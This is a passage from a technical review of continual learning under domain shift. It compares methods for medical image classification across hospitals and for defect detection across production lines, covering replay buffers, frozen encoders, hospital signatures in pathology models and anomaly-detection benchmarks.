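Alignment helped on average for every penalty except Fishr, so any harm from preserving shortcuts doesn't seem to have outweighed its benefit. On the forest data, the versions without alignment did no better than ER-ACE's 37.7%, so the invariance penalty alone appears to have added nothing there, and the gain came from keeping the stored images' statistics close to their old values. On the digit data, the penalty may have contributed, since CORAL and Fishr beat ER-ACE's 67.5% even without alignment.

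A second ablation recomputed the references from the buffer after each new site instead of keeping the originals. This lowered CORAL's score from 91.7 to 88.8 on Camelyon17 and from 84.8 to 73.6 on WM-811K. The fall on WM-811K is suspiciously large, since it leaves CORAL nine points below plain fine-tuning. V-REx also scores only about 76 on WM-811K in the paper's plots of sensitivity to λ and β, compared with 84.1 in the main results. Some of these runs may have used a different set-up, so the size of CORAL's fall is hard to interpret.

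Janetzky and colleagues also tested smaller buffers on the digits, the forest data and CIFAR10C, the other set of corrupted photographs. The table gives averages over the three datasets. (The full-size averages come from the main results.)

| Method | Full buffer | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx with buffer | 59.4 | 57.5 | 58.4 |
| CORAL with buffer | 62.2 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| ER-ACE | 57.4 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
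| FDR, another replay method | 57.3 | 53.8 | 54.8 |

With half the buffer, V-REx still led FDR by nearly four points, but most of that lead came from the digits. CORAL, the best method with a full buffer, lost six points. The test didn't include Camelyon17 or WM-811K, so a hospital can't use it to judge how few patches would be enough.

Changing the target site had a larger effect on the ranking. In the main experiment on the forest data, the target was the Cache la Poudre wilderness area, and plain fine-tuning scored 8.1% while CORAL with a buffer scored 45.2%. When the researchers held back the Rawah area instead, plain fine-tuning scored 49.2%, ahead of every other method they tested, and CORAL scored 38.5%. A result from a single held-out site is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well at the next site.

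### Tuning without earlier validation data

Invariance penalties need careful tuning, because a weak penalty leaves the shortcut in place and a strong one can damage useful features. Janetzky and colleagues searched values of the V-REx penalty weight, λ, from 0.1 to 100,000. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, repeated the search three times, and chose the settings with the best results on held-out images from all the source sites.

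This procedure doesn't fit the limits on keeping data. Trying 20 combinations one after another means starting again at hospital 1 each time, so the developer needs not only that hospital's validation images but also its training images, long after it was supposed to delete the training images.

Even when the data are available, a developer who chooses the penalty by accuracy at the source sites can choose the wrong one. In the tumour example, a model trained with any λ below 200 follows the mark and scores 92.5% on validation images from A and B, while a model trained with any λ above 200 follows the true sign and scores 80%. The developer would therefore choose a λ below 200, and the model would score 10% at the target instead of 80%. DomainBed's results on coloured digits are consistent with this.

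A developer could avoid starting again by training all 20 candidates at hospital 1 before deleting its images, then taking them to hospital 2. If each candidate is a ResNet-18, the weights would take up about 940 MB in total.

If earlier hospitals can't test later models on their own images, the developer can test every candidate model on each new hospital's images before training on them, as with the choice of augmentations. A sequence of four hospitals allows three such tests. Only the last two can compare penalty weights, because the penalty has no effect until a model trains at a second hospital.

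The test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at a later source site. After training at A and B, a candidate that relies on the mark would score 50% at site D and one that relies on the true sign would score 80%, so the developer would choose the second. If the next site resembled A instead, the candidate with the shortcut would score 95% and look better.

Theory might eventually reduce the need for such tests. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) slightly changes the V-REx penalty and derives a scheme for setting its weight. The scheme was developed for training on several sites at once, so a developer whose data arrives one site at a time would still need a buffer or another way to estimate the risks at earlier sites.

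## Frozen pretrained encoders with small stored additions

A developer can take a large encoder that someone else has pretrained, freeze it, and learn only a small addition at each site. Training at hospital 4 then doesn't change the features of hospital 1's patches, so those features can't be forgotten.

The layers above a frozen encoder can still forget. This is probably why plain fine-tuning did worse than joint training in Kumari and colleagues' white-blood-cell tests, where the encoder was frozen.

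### What the developer adds at each site

Many recent encoders are vision transformers. These cut an image into small squares, turn each square into a list of numbers called a token, and pass the tokens through a series of blocks that combine information between them. The developer can add to this in several ways without retraining it:

- A prompt is a few extra trainable tokens. The blocks process them together with the image's own tokens, so they influence the features.
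- An adapter is a small trainable layer that corrects the tokens after a block. With 768 numbers per token and a middle layer of 32, adapters in seven blocks have about 0.34 million weights, compared with 86 million in the encoder.
- A low-rank update adds the product of two thin matrices to one of the encoder's weight matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, an update of rank 8 takes 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

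If all sites share the same prompts and classifier, later training can overwrite them. Oh, Kong and Shin (2026), in *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning*, measured this on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles, such as clipart and sketches. CODA-Prompt, which shares prompts across styles, averaged 71.3% accuracy when tested on each style right after learning it, but 50.6% after learning all six. Separate additions for each site avoid this, but a person or the system must then choose which one to use for each new image.

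### A classifier computed from running totals

The developer can also leave the encoder entirely alone and compute a classifier from feature statistics. Let $Z_s$ hold the features of site $s$, one row per image, and let $Y_s$ hold the labels as numbers. Ridge regression on all $k$ sites looks for the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\sum_{s=1}^{k}\|Z_s W - Y_s\|^2 + \rho\,\|W\|^2,$$

where $\rho$ penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

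$$W = \Big(\sum_{s} Z_s^\top Z_s + \rho I\Big)^{-1}\sum_{s} Z_s^\top Y_s.$$

The images enter only through two sums. After each site, the developer adds that site's $Z_s^\top Z_s$ (how the features vary together) and $Z_s^\top Y_s$ (how they vary with the label) to running totals, then deletes the images. The result is exactly the classifier that ridge regression would find with all the images present, whatever the order of the sites. With 512 features and two classes, the totals take about 0.5 MB, however many sites there are. (They are still statistics about patients, with the privacy limits that implies.)

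In the invented tumour example, the two features are the true sign and the scanner mark. Each is +1 if it points to a tumour and −1 if it doesn't, and the label is also +1 or −1. Each site supplies 100 images, and $\rho$ is zero to keep the numbers simple. The sum of squares for each feature is then 100 per site.

| Data | Sum of sign × mark | Sum of sign × label | Sum of mark × label | Weight on sign | Weight on mark |
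|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mark right for 95%) | 54 | 60 | 90 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| B (mark right for 90%) | 48 | 60 | 80 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| D (mark right for 50%) | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A + B | 102 | 120 | 170 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| A + D | 54 | 120 | 90 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

For A and D, the classifier follows the sign and scores 80% at the target in either order. Plain fine-tuning did this only when D came last, and EWC only with a suitable penalty strength. Because the classifier matches joint training exactly, it learns the same shortcuts. For A and B, both follow the mark and score 10% at the target.

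The match with joint training also applies only to the classifier. Joint training of the whole network could learn better features, which matter a lot on some tasks. In tests by Oh, Kong and Shin, a linear classifier trained on a frozen general-purpose encoder with all domains available at once scored 64.1% on DomainNet and 80.6% on a set of real and fake pictures. Their method, Lamarck, learned prompts and adapters one domain at a time on the same encoder and scored 69.5% and 92.9%.

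Running totals stop being exact once the encoder changes, unless the change is affine. If the new features are $A z + b$, a stored mean $\mu$ becomes $A\mu + b$ and a stored covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. Yang and colleagues use this in their Wi-Fi method to keep adapting after the first site. On their three datasets, this raised final accuracy by 1.1 to 5.9 points over a frozen representation, while leaving the old statistics uncorrected lowered it by 3.4 to 31.0 points. They also prove that stored statistics give the exact squared error on the deleted samples for any linear classifier on such features. They use this result only to limit forgetting, but with fixed features, a developer who keeps each site's totals separately could also use it to compare a new linear classifier's error across sites, which the summary-only version of V-REx couldn't do.

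### Choosing an addition for each image

L2P, an early prompt method, keeps a pool of prompts, each with a learned key, and uses the prompts whose keys are most similar to the image's features. Other methods keep separate prompts or adapters and a separate classifier for each site, so they need a router to choose one of these "experts".

Lamarck's router needs no training. It stores the mean features $\mu_e$ of each site and picks the site with the smallest distance

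$$(z-\mu_e)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_e),$$

where $z$ is the image's features and $\Sigma$ is a covariance pooled over the sites. The router chose the wrong domain for 3.6% to 16.2% of test images, but this cost at most 2.6 points of accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. All the experts know the same classes, so the wrong one is often still right.

The router always picks an expert, even if the image comes from a hospital unlike any in training. Oh, Kong and Shin didn't test that case, but they did measure how accuracy falls when another domain's expert handles an image. The average drop was 5 to 31 points with experts trained after the image's own and 12 to 39 points with experts trained before it. The loss at a new hospital would probably be smaller than these averages, because the router would pick the expert for the most similar site.

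Lamarck also starts each expert from the previous one instead of from scratch. On the fake-picture benchmark, this raised later experts' accuracy on earlier domains from 59.4% to 82.1% (guessing gives 50%). The final scores barely changed, because few images reached the wrong expert. Every image from an unseen hospital goes to some other site's expert, so the benefit could be much larger.

### When each class appears in only one domain

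Yan and colleagues tested ten existing methods, nearly all prompt-based, in a setting where each class appears in only one domain during training. They used four image collections and a vision transformer pretrained on everyday photographs. One collection contains handwritten or printed digits from four sources, and another, CORe50, shows objects against different backgrounds and in different light.

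The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Other domains" are ones that appeared in training, but only with other classes. The last column is for a domain that was not in training, which is the case closest to this report's question.

| Method | What it trains | Digits, class's own domain | Digits, other domains | CORe50, other domains | CORe50, completely new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Prompt | Separate prompts for each step | 45.7 | 0.4 | 24.5 | 39.2 |
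| L2P | Prompt pool | 44.1 | 31.4 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| RanPAC | Mainly a classifier from accumulated statistics | 89.3 | 1.4 | 52.3 | 69.7 |
| SLCA | Whole encoder, at a very low learning rate | 83.1 | 41.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| L2P with Domain Transformation | Prompt pool and corrected classifier | 82.0 | 23.6 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| SLCA with Domain Transformation | Whole encoder and corrected classifier | 87.9 | 52.9 | 83.1 | 83.1 |

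(SLCA's two CORe50 scores are identical to two decimal places, with and without the addition. That may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

Yan and colleagues argue that separate prompts prevent knowledge from passing between domains, while a few shared prompts have too little capacity for many domains. A pool of prompts such as L2P's partly avoids both problems. SLCA, which slowly updates the whole encoder instead of freezing it, was the best existing method on every collection.

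The scores of 0.4% and 1.4% are far below the 10% that guessing among ten digits would give, probably because the design lets the model use a source's appearance as a shortcut to the label. If the model saw the digits 0 and 1 only in source A and 2 and 3 only in source B, it can treat the appearance of source B as evidence for 2 or 3 and mislabel a 0 from that source. RanPAC's CORe50 scores fit this explanation, since it did much better in the completely new domain, which training had not linked to any class, than in domains where it had been trained on other classes.

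Camelyon17 doesn't have this problem, because every hospital in the dataset supplies both tumour and healthy patches. RanPAC's collapse on the digits is therefore a poor reason to reject a ridge classifier for hospitals.

Domain Transformation, Yan and colleagues' own method, tries to fill in the missing combinations of class and domain:

1. It stores the mean and covariance of each class's features from the encoder's last layer, which mostly reflect the class.
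2. For each domain, it stores the features of 16 images at every layer, since the middle layers reflect the domain more.
3. It trains a small network to combine the two into features of, say, a 0 as it would look in source B.
4. It retrains the classifier on these artificial features together with samples from the stored statistics, then discards the small network.

The method raised SLCA's score on other domains in all four collections. It lowered L2P's digits score from 31.4% to 23.6%, although the paper says it improves L2P there too. In a second digits test with one source held back completely, SLCA rose from 45.1% to 54.8%, but this is weak evidence because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of 13.5 and 5.6. The gains may not carry over when every hospital has all the classes, because there are then no missing combinations to fill. The method also stores features of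 individual images, so it is less private than a method that stores only averages.

### Medical methods without replay

*Residual SODAP* (Oh, Bae and Shin, 2026) adapts the prompt approach to medical images. It gives most prompts a weight of exactly zero for any one image, so that irrelevant ones add no noise. From the second site on, it freezes the old prompts and adds the new ones at a tenth of their strength. It also stores the mean and variance of each class's features and draws artificial features from them to stop the classifier from forgetting.

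They trained it on three collections of retinal photographs in turn, to grade eye damage from diabetes, and on three collections of skin images. These are average accuracies, with forgetting in brackets, both in per cent:

| Method | Retina | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| EWC (an online version) | 71.5 (17.4) | 70.8 (15.7) |
| DER++, which replays real images | 60.7 (28.8) | 72.2 (9.9) |
| OS-Prompt++ | 76.9 (11.3) | 72.5 (6.3) |
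| Residual SODAP | 85.0 (4.7) | 76.0 (3.1) |

The artificial features account for only 1.5 points of the retinal score, while refining how the method matches images to prompts accounts for 4.2. All the scores come from collections used in training, so the paper shows that a frozen encoder with prompts can forget little on medical images, but not that it works at a new clinic. The same limit applies to Lamarck and to Yang and colleagues' method.

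Two related methods do not follow the buffer-free, frozen approach. In *Privacy-Aware Continual Self-Supervised Learning on Multi-Window Chest Computed Tomography*, Tasai, Li and colleagues (2025) keep updating the encoder and store individual feature vectors from the first stage. Their two domains are display settings for chest CT, not hospitals, and they fine-tune the finished encoder on labelled images before testing it. In *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026) freeze the whole model and give it access to a growing set of labelled examples, so their method needs real data from earlier sites. They argue that a single set of statistics per class can't represent a class whose relationship to the images differs between sites. The running totals also have this weakness because they produce one linear rule for all hospitals.

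### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

A frozen encoder passes on whatever its features contain, which in pathology includes clear information about the hospital an image came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology encoders on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres. A simple classifier on the features of UNI, a widely used encoder, identified the centre with 95.6% accuracy but the cancer type with 71.3%. For Phikon-v2, the figures were 99.3% and 83.0%.

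Another measure was the number of each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space that had the same cancer type, divided by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading patch came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) presents PathoROB, a larger benchmark that covers 20 encoders and 34 medical centres, and reports weaknesses in all 20 encoders. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, the hospital could be predicted from the encoders' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital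 that the classifier had linked to healthy tissue.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, test on Camelyon slides whether each patch lies closer to patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals or to patches with the other diagnosis from its own hospital. The last column gives the share of patches that lie at least as close to the second group as to the first.

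| Encoder | Tumour or normal, accuracy (%) | Hospital, accuracy (%) | Hospital dominates (% of patches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3 | 92.7 | 9.2 |
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | 65.1 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 93.2 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 34.5 |

UNI and Virchow2 are nearly equal in accuracy at telling tumour from normal tissue, but their features are organised very differently. By median margin, the hospital dominated the features of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders more than it did those of DINOv2-B, which wasn't trained specifically on pathology. Specialised pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee features that carry over better.

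The signature becomes a useful shortcut when disease rates differ between hospitals, as in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia experiments. A ridge classifier computed from all the hospitals would then learn the shortcut as readily as joint training would. Grisi and colleagues found that encoders with better margins lost less accuracy when such a shortcut was available, so the choice of encoder is a safeguard.

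Developers can also try to remove the hospital signature. Zhang (2025) trained a small adapter on public slides to do this and largely kept the accuracy on disease. This method needs slides from several hospitals at once, but a public collection can supply them before the model reaches the first private hospital. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a low-rank update with strong augmentation and found fewer traces of the source dataset. However, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) notes that in Kömen and colleagues' tests, even standardising the stain and correcting the features together didn't eliminate the performance drop between centres.

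*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports that UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed well on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner, especially when training included a few slides with varied stains. This is an easier test than a new hospital, where the patients and the way disease is labelled also differ.

These encoders are all for pathology. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital from chest X-rays almost perfectly, which is reason to expect the same problem in radiology, but each radiology encoder would need its own test.

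### Whether the encoder has already seen the target site

A hospital treated as "unseen" in a test may have supplied images for the encoder's pretraining. Such pretraining usually needs no labels, but the encoder could still have learned how the hospital's stain and scanner affect its images. The test would then resemble domain adaptation and could overstate accuracy at a new hospital.

The sources of pretraining data make this a practical concern. Phikon was pretrained on The Cancer Genome Atlas, and UNI on data from Massachusetts General Hospital, Brigham and Women's Hospital and a tissue consortium, according to *A new era in computational pathology*. Virchow was pretrained on 1.5 million slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, and Virchow2 added data from institutions around the world, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. *Atlas 2* (2026) used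 5.5 million slides from Charité, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic. In de Jong and colleagues' comparison, all the patches came from The Cancer Genome Atlas and one of the five centres was Memorial Sloan Kettering, so the sources were not entirely new to either Phikon or Virchow.

Camelyon is a safer test because Grisi and colleagues found that only one of their 20 encoders, GPFM, was reported to have used it in pretraining, although some developers disclose only part of their data. Overlap clearly didn't make GPFM robust, since the hospital dominated for 75.3% of its Camelyon patches. Overlap may have helped Midnight-12k, which was pretrained only on The Cancer Genome Atlas and ranked first on slides from the atlas but seventh on Camelyon.

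A developer can reduce the uncertainty by choosing an encoder whose published sources exclude the target hospital, or by repeating the test with an encoder trained only on everyday photographs. If the pathology encoder's advantage is large at a hospital in its pretraining data but small at others, that overlap is a likely reason.

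## Defect inspection on production lines

WM-811K contains labelled examples of every failure pattern, but many production lines have nothing comparable. Defects are rare, and a new line may not have produced a defective part yet. Products and tolerances also change, so a scratch that is acceptable on one part may be a reason to reject another. When production moves to a new line, the lighting, camera and material can all change at once.

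Good parts, on the other hand, are plentiful, easy to photograph and much more alike than patients are. Many inspection systems therefore learn only from good parts and reject anything that looks different, an approach called anomaly detection.

### PatchCore step by step

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, which many later methods build on or use for comparison. It trains no network:

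1. A frozen network, pretrained on everyday photographs, turns each image of a good part into a grid of 28 × 28 feature vectors, one per patch. The features come from the network's middle layers, because the last layers lose fine detail. Averaging each vector with its neighbours makes small shifts in position matter less.
2. The vectors from all the good parts go into a memory bank.
3. To shrink the bank, the method repeatedly picks the vector farthest from those it has already picked, and stops at a set share, such as 1%. This covers the range of normal appearance better than a random sample.
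4. For a new part $x$, the method finds the distance from each patch's vector $z_p(x)$ to the nearest vector $m$ in the bank $M$. The largest of these distances is the part's anomaly score:

$$s(x) = \max_{p}\,\min_{m \in M}\,\|z_p(x) - m\|.$$

The full method also adjusts the score according to how unusual the nearest stored vector is. The system rejects the part if the score is above a threshold.

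MVTec AD, the standard benchmark, has images of 15 products and materials, with only defect-free examples for training. PatchCore reached an AUC of 99.1% when it kept a quarter of its bank of features from those training images, and 99.0% when it kept 1%. With the larger bank and the best threshold, it misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images. Finding that threshold requires labelled defects, which a new line doesn't have.

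### Why the memory bank conflicts with deleting data

The memory bank is the detector, so a factory can't delete it after training and still inspect parts. Storage space is a minor problem. A product with 200 to 300 training images has about 200,000 vectors before reduction, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). At 1,024 four-byte numbers per vector, they take up about 0.8 GB, and reducing them to 1% would leave about 8 MB.

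Confidentiality is the larger problem, because every stored vector describes a patch of one real part. Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions suggest that a rough image can be recovered from such vectors, especially those from earlier layers. Picking the most distant vectors also favours unusual details, which may be the ones a customer most wants to protect.

*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) builds the bank from a stream of images without holding all the vectors in memory at once, but the finished bank still contains vectors from real patches. An older method, PaDiM, stores only a mean and covariance for each position in the image. In Roth and colleagues' comparison, it reached an AUC of 95.3%, or 97.9% with a network chosen to suit the problem. Storing these statistics instead of individual vectors therefore lowered AUC by between one and four points. PaDiM also depends more on every part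 lying in the same position.

### Why a new lamp causes false alarms

A brighter lamp changes the features of every patch, including those of good parts. The bank contains no vectors from the new lighting, so distances to the nearest stored vectors tend to rise. Because the score depends on the single worst patch, a small rise matters more.

Suppose each of the 784 patches of a good part independently has a 0.003% chance of exceeding the threshold. The system then rejects 2.3% of good parts. If the new lamp raises the chance per patch to 0.03%, the system rejects 21%. Neighbouring patches aren't independent in practice, so the actual figures would differ.

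This problem may not show up in the AUC at all. If the new lamp raised every score by the same amount, defective parts would still rank above good ones as often as before, so the AUC wouldn't change. But a threshold set under the old lamp might now reject every part.

### How a few false alarms become thousands of rejected parts

Suppose a line makes 100,000 parts a day, 0.1% of them defective, and the system catches 95% of the defects. The table shows the effect of false alarms rising from 1% to 3% of good parts, and compares the line with MVTec AD's test set, where 73% of the images show defects.

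| | Production line | MVTec AD test set |
|---|---|---|
| Good parts | 99,900 | 467 |
| Defective parts | 100 | 1,258 |
| Good parts rejected at 1% | 999 | 5 |
| Good parts rejected at 3% | 2,997 | 14 |
| Share of rejected parts that are defective, at 1% | 8.7% | 99.6% |
| Share of rejected parts that are defective, at 3% | 3.1% | 98.8% |

On the line, a rise of two percentage points in the false-alarm rate means scrapping or rechecking about 2,000 more good parts every day to find the same 95 defects. The same rise would be hard to notice on the MVTec AD benchmark, which has about 31 good test images per product. With so few images, even a detector that rejected none of them could have a true false-alarm rate as high as 9%.

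A threshold can fail even when the lighting stays the same. Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, set each method's threshold so that 97.5% of the training scores fell below it. Their own method, DINOSaur, which resembles PatchCore, reached an AUC of 96.8% on MVTec AD. It found 99.1% of the defects, but its accuracy was only 82.9%. Since 27% of the test images showed good parts, these figures imply that it rejected about 60% of the good parts instead of the expected 2.5%. One likely reason is that the training images got unusually low scores because the bank contained some of their own patches. A factory can avoid this by setting the threshold on images of good parts that it left out of the bank.

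### The incremental unified framework

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Unified Framework for Small Defect Inspection*, wanted one network that could learn new products without a memory bank. Their framework (IUF) trains a network to reconstruct the features of good parts. The network has never learned to reconstruct defects, so a large error suggests one. Three additions limit forgetting:

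- A second network learns to recognise the product, and its features guide the reconstruction. This helps keep the products apart inside the shared network.
- An extra loss term squeezes each product's features into a few main directions, which leaves room for later products.
- When a new product arrives, the method ranks the feature directions by their importance to earlier products. It multiplies the weight update along the $c$-th direction by $k \log c$, where $k$ is a setting. The factor is zero for the most important direction and grows for the less important ones.

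IUF keeps old weights and feature directions but no images or patch vectors, so it is buffer-free. It requires a label for the product shown in each training image, which a factory can normally supply.

In one test on MVTec AD, the network learned ten products together and then five more one at a time. IUF's final AUC was 94.2%. UniAD, an earlier multi-product network, scored 76.6% with no protection against forgetting and 89.6% with EWC. Removing IUF's product recognition lowered its AUC to 84.2%, removing the restricted updates lowered it to 85.6%, and removing the squeezing term lowered it only to 93.4%.

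Tang and colleagues add new products in every test, and their final scores cover products the network trained on. They don't test a familiar product under new conditions or a production line the network hasn't seen.

### Later methods for adding products

Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Bounded Continuation of Greedy Sampling for Continual Anomaly Detection*, compared IUF with later methods and with their own, ContCore. ContCore keeps a PatchCore-style bank of vectors of fixed size. For each new product, it adds the vectors farthest from those already in the bank, then reduces the combined set to at most 20,000. The table gives the final AUC on MVTec AD in per cent.

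| Method | Keeps from earlier products | 15 products, one at a time | 10 together, then 5 one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Current weights | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| IUF | Weights and feature directions | 71.8 | 94.2 |
| CDAD (2025) | Weights and feature directions | 76.0 | 94.9 |
| UCAD (2024) | Prompts and real patch vectors | 93.0 | 91.2 |
| ContCore | Real patch vectors | 98.8 | 98.9 |

The buffer-free methods did well only when they were first trained on ten products together. When products arrived one at a time, IUF scored below UniAD, which has no protection against forgetting. ContCore scores well, but it stores features of real parts, so it solves the storage problem but not the confidentiality problem. When the twelve products of VisA, another benchmark, were added after all of MVTec AD, ContCore scored 94.3% and IUF 82.4%. These tests, too, cover only products the models were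 trained on.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?*, found that a low final score can have different causes. When products arrived one at a time, CDAD averaged 91.7% immediately after learning each product but 63.3% at the end, so it forgot a great deal. IUF fell only from 75.7% to 74.0%, so its low final score came mainly from never having learned the products well.

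Weatherly and Lin report 50.8% for IUF, which is close to guessing. They suggest its design may depend on defect examples, but Tang and colleagues describe training on normal images only. Chae and colleagues used the released code, so a difference in set-up seems more likely to explain the gap.

Chae and colleagues instead build a separate detector for each product and never change it. The system compares a new image with each product's stored patches and uses the detector for the closest match. It picked the right detector for every test image. With 196 vectors per product (about 0.6 MB), the AUC was 96.2% on MVTec AD and 82.6% on VisA. With a separately trained network per product (about 246 MB each), the AUC was 99.75% and 98.93%, respectively.

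Chae and colleagues' method may work well without a buffer of stored patches, although they didn't test it that way. The trained networks need the patches only to recognise the product, not to detect defects. In another of their experiments, comparing an image with each product's mean features recognised every product correctly in both benchmarks. A factory could therefore keep one network and one set of mean features per product, or just the networks if the factory already knows which product the line is making.

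They also tested ReplayCAD, a generative replay method from 2025. A single network scored 98.9% when trained on real images of all the MVTec AD products together, and 94.3% when trained on one product at a time with generated images of earlier ones. Separate networks of the same type averaged 95.7%, so generated replay did worse than keeping the old detectors unchanged.

*InCLAD* (Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo, 2026) presents a larger benchmark, with 17 sequences of products from five datasets. Storing samples or adapting the method in other ways raised AUC from 58.8% to 73.7%, averaged over nine methods and the sequences within single datasets. AUC was 76.4% when the sequence started with easy products and 70.8% when it started with hard ones. The tests cover only products the model has already trained on.

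Chae and colleagues note that each product looks the same throughout their sequences. Their result is good evidence that adding a product doesn't require retraining, but it doesn't show that a fixed detector would keep working if the same product moved to another line.

### New conditions for the same product

Weatherly and Lin tested models under changing conditions, using images of magnetic tiles. They created ten steps of increasingly strong colour changes, blur, or geometric distortion such as rotation and shear. They trained each model on defect-free tiles at each step in turn. The table gives the final AUC over all ten steps, in per cent.

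| Method | Colour | Blur | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUF | 52.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| UCAD | 56.6 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| PatchCore with replay | 83.6 | 83.2 | 50.9 |
| DINOSaur | 92.8 | 89.1 | 51.9 |

DINOSaur keeps a separate bank of patches for each step, so later steps can't overwrite earlier ones. It compares each patch only with stored patches from nearby positions. No method handled the geometric changes well, so inspection could fail in any factory where a camera might move.

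Even the good results don't show how a detector handles an unfamiliar condition, because every test condition had appeared in training. The changes were also artificial and applied one type at a time, while moving to a new line may change the colour, focus and camera angle together.

### Benchmarks with unfamiliar lighting

*Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) trained detectors on normal MVTec AD images and tested them on versions with altered brightness, contrast, blur or noise. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues introduced MVTec AD 2 in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025) because scores on older benchmarks had become too close together. It uses real lighting changes, with eight kinds of product each photographed under at least four lighting conditions, including underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources.

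Some detectors perform much worse when the lighting changes. According to *SuperAD* (2025), the established method MSFlow scored 51.1% lower at marking defective areas under mixed lighting than on the standard test.

More recent results are better. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested a detector that takes its reference for normal appearance from the test image, which should make it less sensitive to lighting than one that uses a stored bank. Under three changed lighting conditions, the six-prototype version lost 1.7, 0.2 and 2.5 points of AUC, and 9.3, 3.4 and 5.9 points on its score for marking defective areas. The figures come from one training run with only 4 to 12 good images per product and condition. They also compare good and defective parts under the same lighting, so they wouldn't show whether a lighting change raised all anomaly scores and pushed good parts over a fixed threshold.

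MVTec AD 2 tests a model under new conditions on a product it was trained on, but does not test sequential training or a different factory. Most public datasets are less realistic. *ISP-AD*, which introduces a dataset of screen-printed products, reports that they favour ideal imaging conditions and so make methods look more useful than they are.

### Using defects from another line

When a new production line has only good parts, examples of defects from an older line can sometimes be used instead. *Cross-domain Transfer of Defect Features in Technical Domains Based on Partial Target Data* (Schlagenhauf and Scheurenbrand, 2023) used strip steel as the source and ball-screw spindles, machine parts that wear out, as the target. The source had 21,806 images of good steel and 2,018 of defective steel. The target had 1,896 training images of good spindles, and the researchers withheld all 5,240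 images of spindles with pitting, a kind of surface damage, from training.

They trained an encoder with a modified triplet loss. The standard version compares three images:

$$\max\big(0,\; \|e_a - e_p\| - \|e_a - e_n\| + \alpha\big).$$

Here $e_a$, $e_p$ and $e_n$ are the features of an anchor image, a positive image that should be close to the anchor, and a negative image that should be farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. If the anchor shows good steel, the positive a good spindle and the negative defective steel, the loss trains the encoder to ignore the difference between steel and spindles but keep the difference between good and damaged surfaces.

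Schlagenhauf and Scheurenbrand report that this method clearly outperformed the others they tested. It relies on defects looking similar on both products, and they chose the type of steel defect that most resembled pitting.

Because every spindle image in the training data shows a good part, an encoder could also learn the shortcut that anything that looks like a spindle is good. The results suggest that the encoder didn't rely mainly on this shortcut for the spindles, but a developer on a new line couldn't check this until the first real defect appeared.

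The method needs images from the target line and the older line at the same time, so it doesn't meet the constraints of continual domain generalisation. If the older line's images are no longer available, a public collection of defects, like the one that supplied the steel images in this experiment, could replace them.

### No test at an unseen factory

No public test combines sequential training, deletion of earlier data and an unseen factory. Janetzky and colleagues' experiment on WM-811K comes closest, but its target is a new group of production lots rather than a new factory, it uses labelled failure patterns, and its best methods keep real samples. Marcjan and colleagues leave stronger shifts between factories to future work.

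A company that makes the same product on several lines could run the test itself. It would train a detector on all but one of the lines, one at a time, deleting each line's images before moving to the next, and then use the detector on the remaining line without adjusting it. The test would need many more good parts than the public benchmarks offer. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the company would have to inspect about 3,000 good parts from the remaining line with no false alarms.

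## Joint training across sites, and adaptation at the new site

The methods described so far train at one site at a time and use no data from the target site. Either condition can sometimes be relaxed. If the hospitals keep their own images, they can train one model together without sending them anywhere. If the new hospital has unlabelled images, the model can adjust to them before or during use.

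### Averaging models trained at separate sites

In federated learning, each site keeps its own data and shares only its model. *Introduction and Comparison of Novel Decentral Learning Schemes with Multiple Data Pools* describes the usual cycle, which is called a round. A central server sends the current model to every site, each site trains it on its own data, and the server averages the trained models into a new one. The rounds continue until the model stops improving.

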